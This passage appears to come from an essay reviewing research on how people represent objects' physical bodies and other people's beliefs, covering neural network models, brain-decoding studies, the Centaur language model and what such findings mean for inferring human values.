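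Limited resources may explain why the representations are rough. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, found that small neural networks trained to outline objects also filled in hollows, while larger ones kept more detail. Coarseness depends on training as well as size, though. A later paper, *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 versions of such networks. Their outlines were too coarse early in training, too fine at the end, and closest to people's somewhere in between. Larger networks tended to reach this point sooner.

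Simple geometric operations on the true outlines matched the human effect just as well as the networks did. The networks show one way rough bodies can arise, but their fit is no evidence that people's brains use the same one. The finding about people still suggests that one object may have two representations. A woman who loves a vase for its deeply scalloped rim must represent that rim somewhere, but the body she uses to predict whether the vase will hit the tap may not include it.

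### Doing without other people's beliefs

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation. With five possible goals and four possible beliefs, an observer has to work out what an agent would do under 20 combinations before she can interpret a single step. She could save effort by considering only the few most likely combinations, planning only a few steps ahead, or assuming that the agent will repeat a habit. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) models another kind of selection, in which people attribute the beliefs that best explain an action. Apperly (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether people have concepts such as belief, and have neglected how people generate and select particular thoughts to attribute to someone.

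People may also leave beliefs out altogether. In *Belief Neglect* (Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman, 2025), participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict the agents' behaviour without them. This seemed to be the default, since participants became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required them. The finding is compatible with the food-truck experiment, which asked people directly what the student believed and so can't show that people work out a passer-by's beliefs when nobody asks. Everyday life may provide some of the same training, for example when a colleague keeps turning up at the wrong room.

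*Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) calculates when it makes sense to ignore the content of beliefs. In its model, someone puts an item in one of several boxes, and an actor may or may not see which one. The item may then move without the actor noticing. An observer knows where the item is and has to predict which box the actor will open. She can record what the actor believes, or just whether the actor knows where the item is.

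In one example there are three boxes, the actor sees the item 20 per cent of the time, and the item moves to a random box 5 per cent of the time. Recording only "knows" or "doesn't know" takes an average of 0.70 bits, while recording either ignorance or the box where the actor last saw the item takes 1.04. The actor has a false belief less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3), so the simpler record rarely leads to a worse prediction. Observers with little capacity did best by tracking knowledge, and only those with more capacity tracked beliefs. Representing beliefs is worthwhile when actors usually see the item and it often moves.

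Quillien and Taylor-Davies point out that their low-capacity observers tend to fail in the same situations as young children and other primates. But the simplest version of the strategy doesn't fully explain children's answers on the standard false-belief task. An observer who thinks Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is should expect him to look in either place, but three-year-olds usually say he will look where it really is.

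### Brain activity during physical prediction

Jason Fischer and colleagues (2016) looked for brain regions involved in physical prediction. They scanned people who watched films of unstable towers and judged either which way each tower would fall or whether it had more blue or yellow blocks. Both tasks used the same films, so what people saw can't explain a difference in activity. Regions in the frontal and parietal lobes responded more when people judged how the tower would fall. These regions also responded more when people predicted the motion of dots that moved like bouncing balls than when the dots moved like people interacting. However, the regions overlap with areas involved in planning actions and in difficult tasks generally.

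Researchers use decoding to study what a brain region represents, because more activity in the region during a task doesn't show this. They train a computer program to use patterns of brain activity to tell two conditions apart, then test it on new patterns. Sarah Schwettmann, Joshua Tenenbaum and Nancy Kanwisher (2019) used decoding to look for mass, which people cannot see. They showed people films in which objects behaved as though they were heavy or light. A program trained on brain activity from one kind of event could tell heavy from light objects in another, which it could not have done if it had learned only how a particular splash looked. This worked even when people were attending to colour.

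Pramod and colleagues (2025) looked for predictions in the same frontal and parietal regions. Activity there distinguished objects that were touching from objects that were not, and similar patterns appeared when people could foresee a contact that had not happened yet. A physics engine should produce this result, which is harder to explain if the regions respond only to what is on the screen. But a system that has learned rules about which objects will meet could predict contact too, without simulating the movement in between.

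### Brain activity and other people's beliefs

Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues (2017) scanned people's brains while they read stories about what characters believed and felt. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, distinguished beliefs with good evidence from beliefs with poor evidence. Patterns there and in the matching region on the left distinguished what a character had seen from what the character had heard. A different region, in the middle of the frontal lobe, distinguished pleasant from unpleasant feelings. This gives some support to the claim that these states are separable, because features of what a character knows and how the character feels could be decoded from different regions.

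Mohsen Jamali and colleagues (2021) recorded single neurons in the frontal lobes of patients having brain surgery. Some neurons responded differently to another person's true and false beliefs, and distinguished those beliefs from the patient's own. Their activity also carried information about what the other person believed. Recording single neurons gives far more detail than brain scans, but only from patients and small patches of brain.

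Decoding can show that information is present in the brain, but not that the brain uses it. In the video model V-JEPA 2, for example, the encoder contained information about a hidden ball that the predictor did not use. The decoded variable may also be different from the one in the theory but correlated with it. A decoder meant to detect "justified belief" might instead detect "sensible character", because the two go together in most stories.

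To test whether a brain state affects judgement, researchers have to change it. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the right temporo-parietal junction while people judged moral stories. People then relied less on the characters' beliefs and judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. This suggests that the region influences judgements of value, which decoding alone can't show. But the samples were small, and because the pulses also disrupt nearby activity, the experiment doesn't isolate a brain state that represents one character's belief.

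### Predicting people without named variables

A model can also predict people well without anyone giving it variables for goals, beliefs or masses. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur by training a large language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than established psychological models did. It also predicted choices well with some new cover stories and in some new tasks, and the training made its internal states better at predicting human brain activity.

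Judged on prediction alone, Centaur is a strong rival to every model with explicit variables, but its critics say that it predicts behaviour without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that it could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a command to always choose the same option, but Centaur still often predicted the original participants' choices. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers rather than on understanding the task.

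These failures show that Centaur doesn't work as people do, but they don't show that the explicit models are right, since those would also fail outside the tasks they were built for. Binz and colleagues sensibly compare the two to find what the simpler models miss. Where Centaur predicts people's choices and a simpler model doesn't, the choices follow a pattern that the simpler model lacks, and researchers can look for it.

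A learned model might also contain variables that nobody put there. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) devised a test for such variables that doesn't assume the model thinks like a person. They described a man's beliefs and desires about fruit in two containers and asked GPT-4o which container he would choose. They applied Bayes's rule to its answers to work out what it should infer about his beliefs and desires from his choice, then asked it for those inferences directly.

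The two sets of answers were not positively correlated. In an equivalent story about films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. GPT-4o therefore didn't seem to use one model of the man's mind in both directions. The tested version dates from May 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But researchers could also give the test to people, by having the same participants predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions. If each person's inferences followed from that person's own predictions, including unusual ones, this would be better evidence than a good fit to average judgements that people use one causal model for both tasks.

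### What each claim would mean for a value

In Wentworth's argument, a person's utility u(X) depends on latent variables X. Suppose all we know is that a model with a variable for intention predicts how much a woman blames a colleague who threw away her lunch. Then "she cares whether he meant it" is a useful summary of her judgements in the cases tested, but the variable might exist only in the model and not in her mind. We would also have little reason to trust the model in a new kind of case, where another model that fitted her judgements equally well might predict something else.

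If she computes something equivalent to his intention, new evidence about what he believed should change how much she blames him, even if it reaches her in a form that no experiment has used. But she may not compute it every time. Most studies of intention and blame tell participants what the character believed. A woman who finds her lunch in the bin has to infer this, and if people neglect beliefs by default, she may be angry before she has considered whether he thought the bag was empty. On Yasawa, an exercise in thinking about thoughts changed how people judged accidents and failed attempts to do harm. Experimenters could show people a film of the lunch being thrown away, ask how much they blame the man, ask what he believed, and then ask about blame again. If the blame fell, their first answer would have been a poor guide to how much his intention matters to them.

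Suppose, finally, that neuroscientists found a separate state in her brain that represents his intention. They could then check whether she had considered it without prompting her to by asking. They might also settle some questions that her behaviour leaves open, such as whether she overlooked his intention or noticed it and gave it no weight. But they would not learn from this state what he intended, which is what her value is about. If a magnetic pulse made her represent him as innocent, she would feel less wronged, but he would still have intended the same harm.
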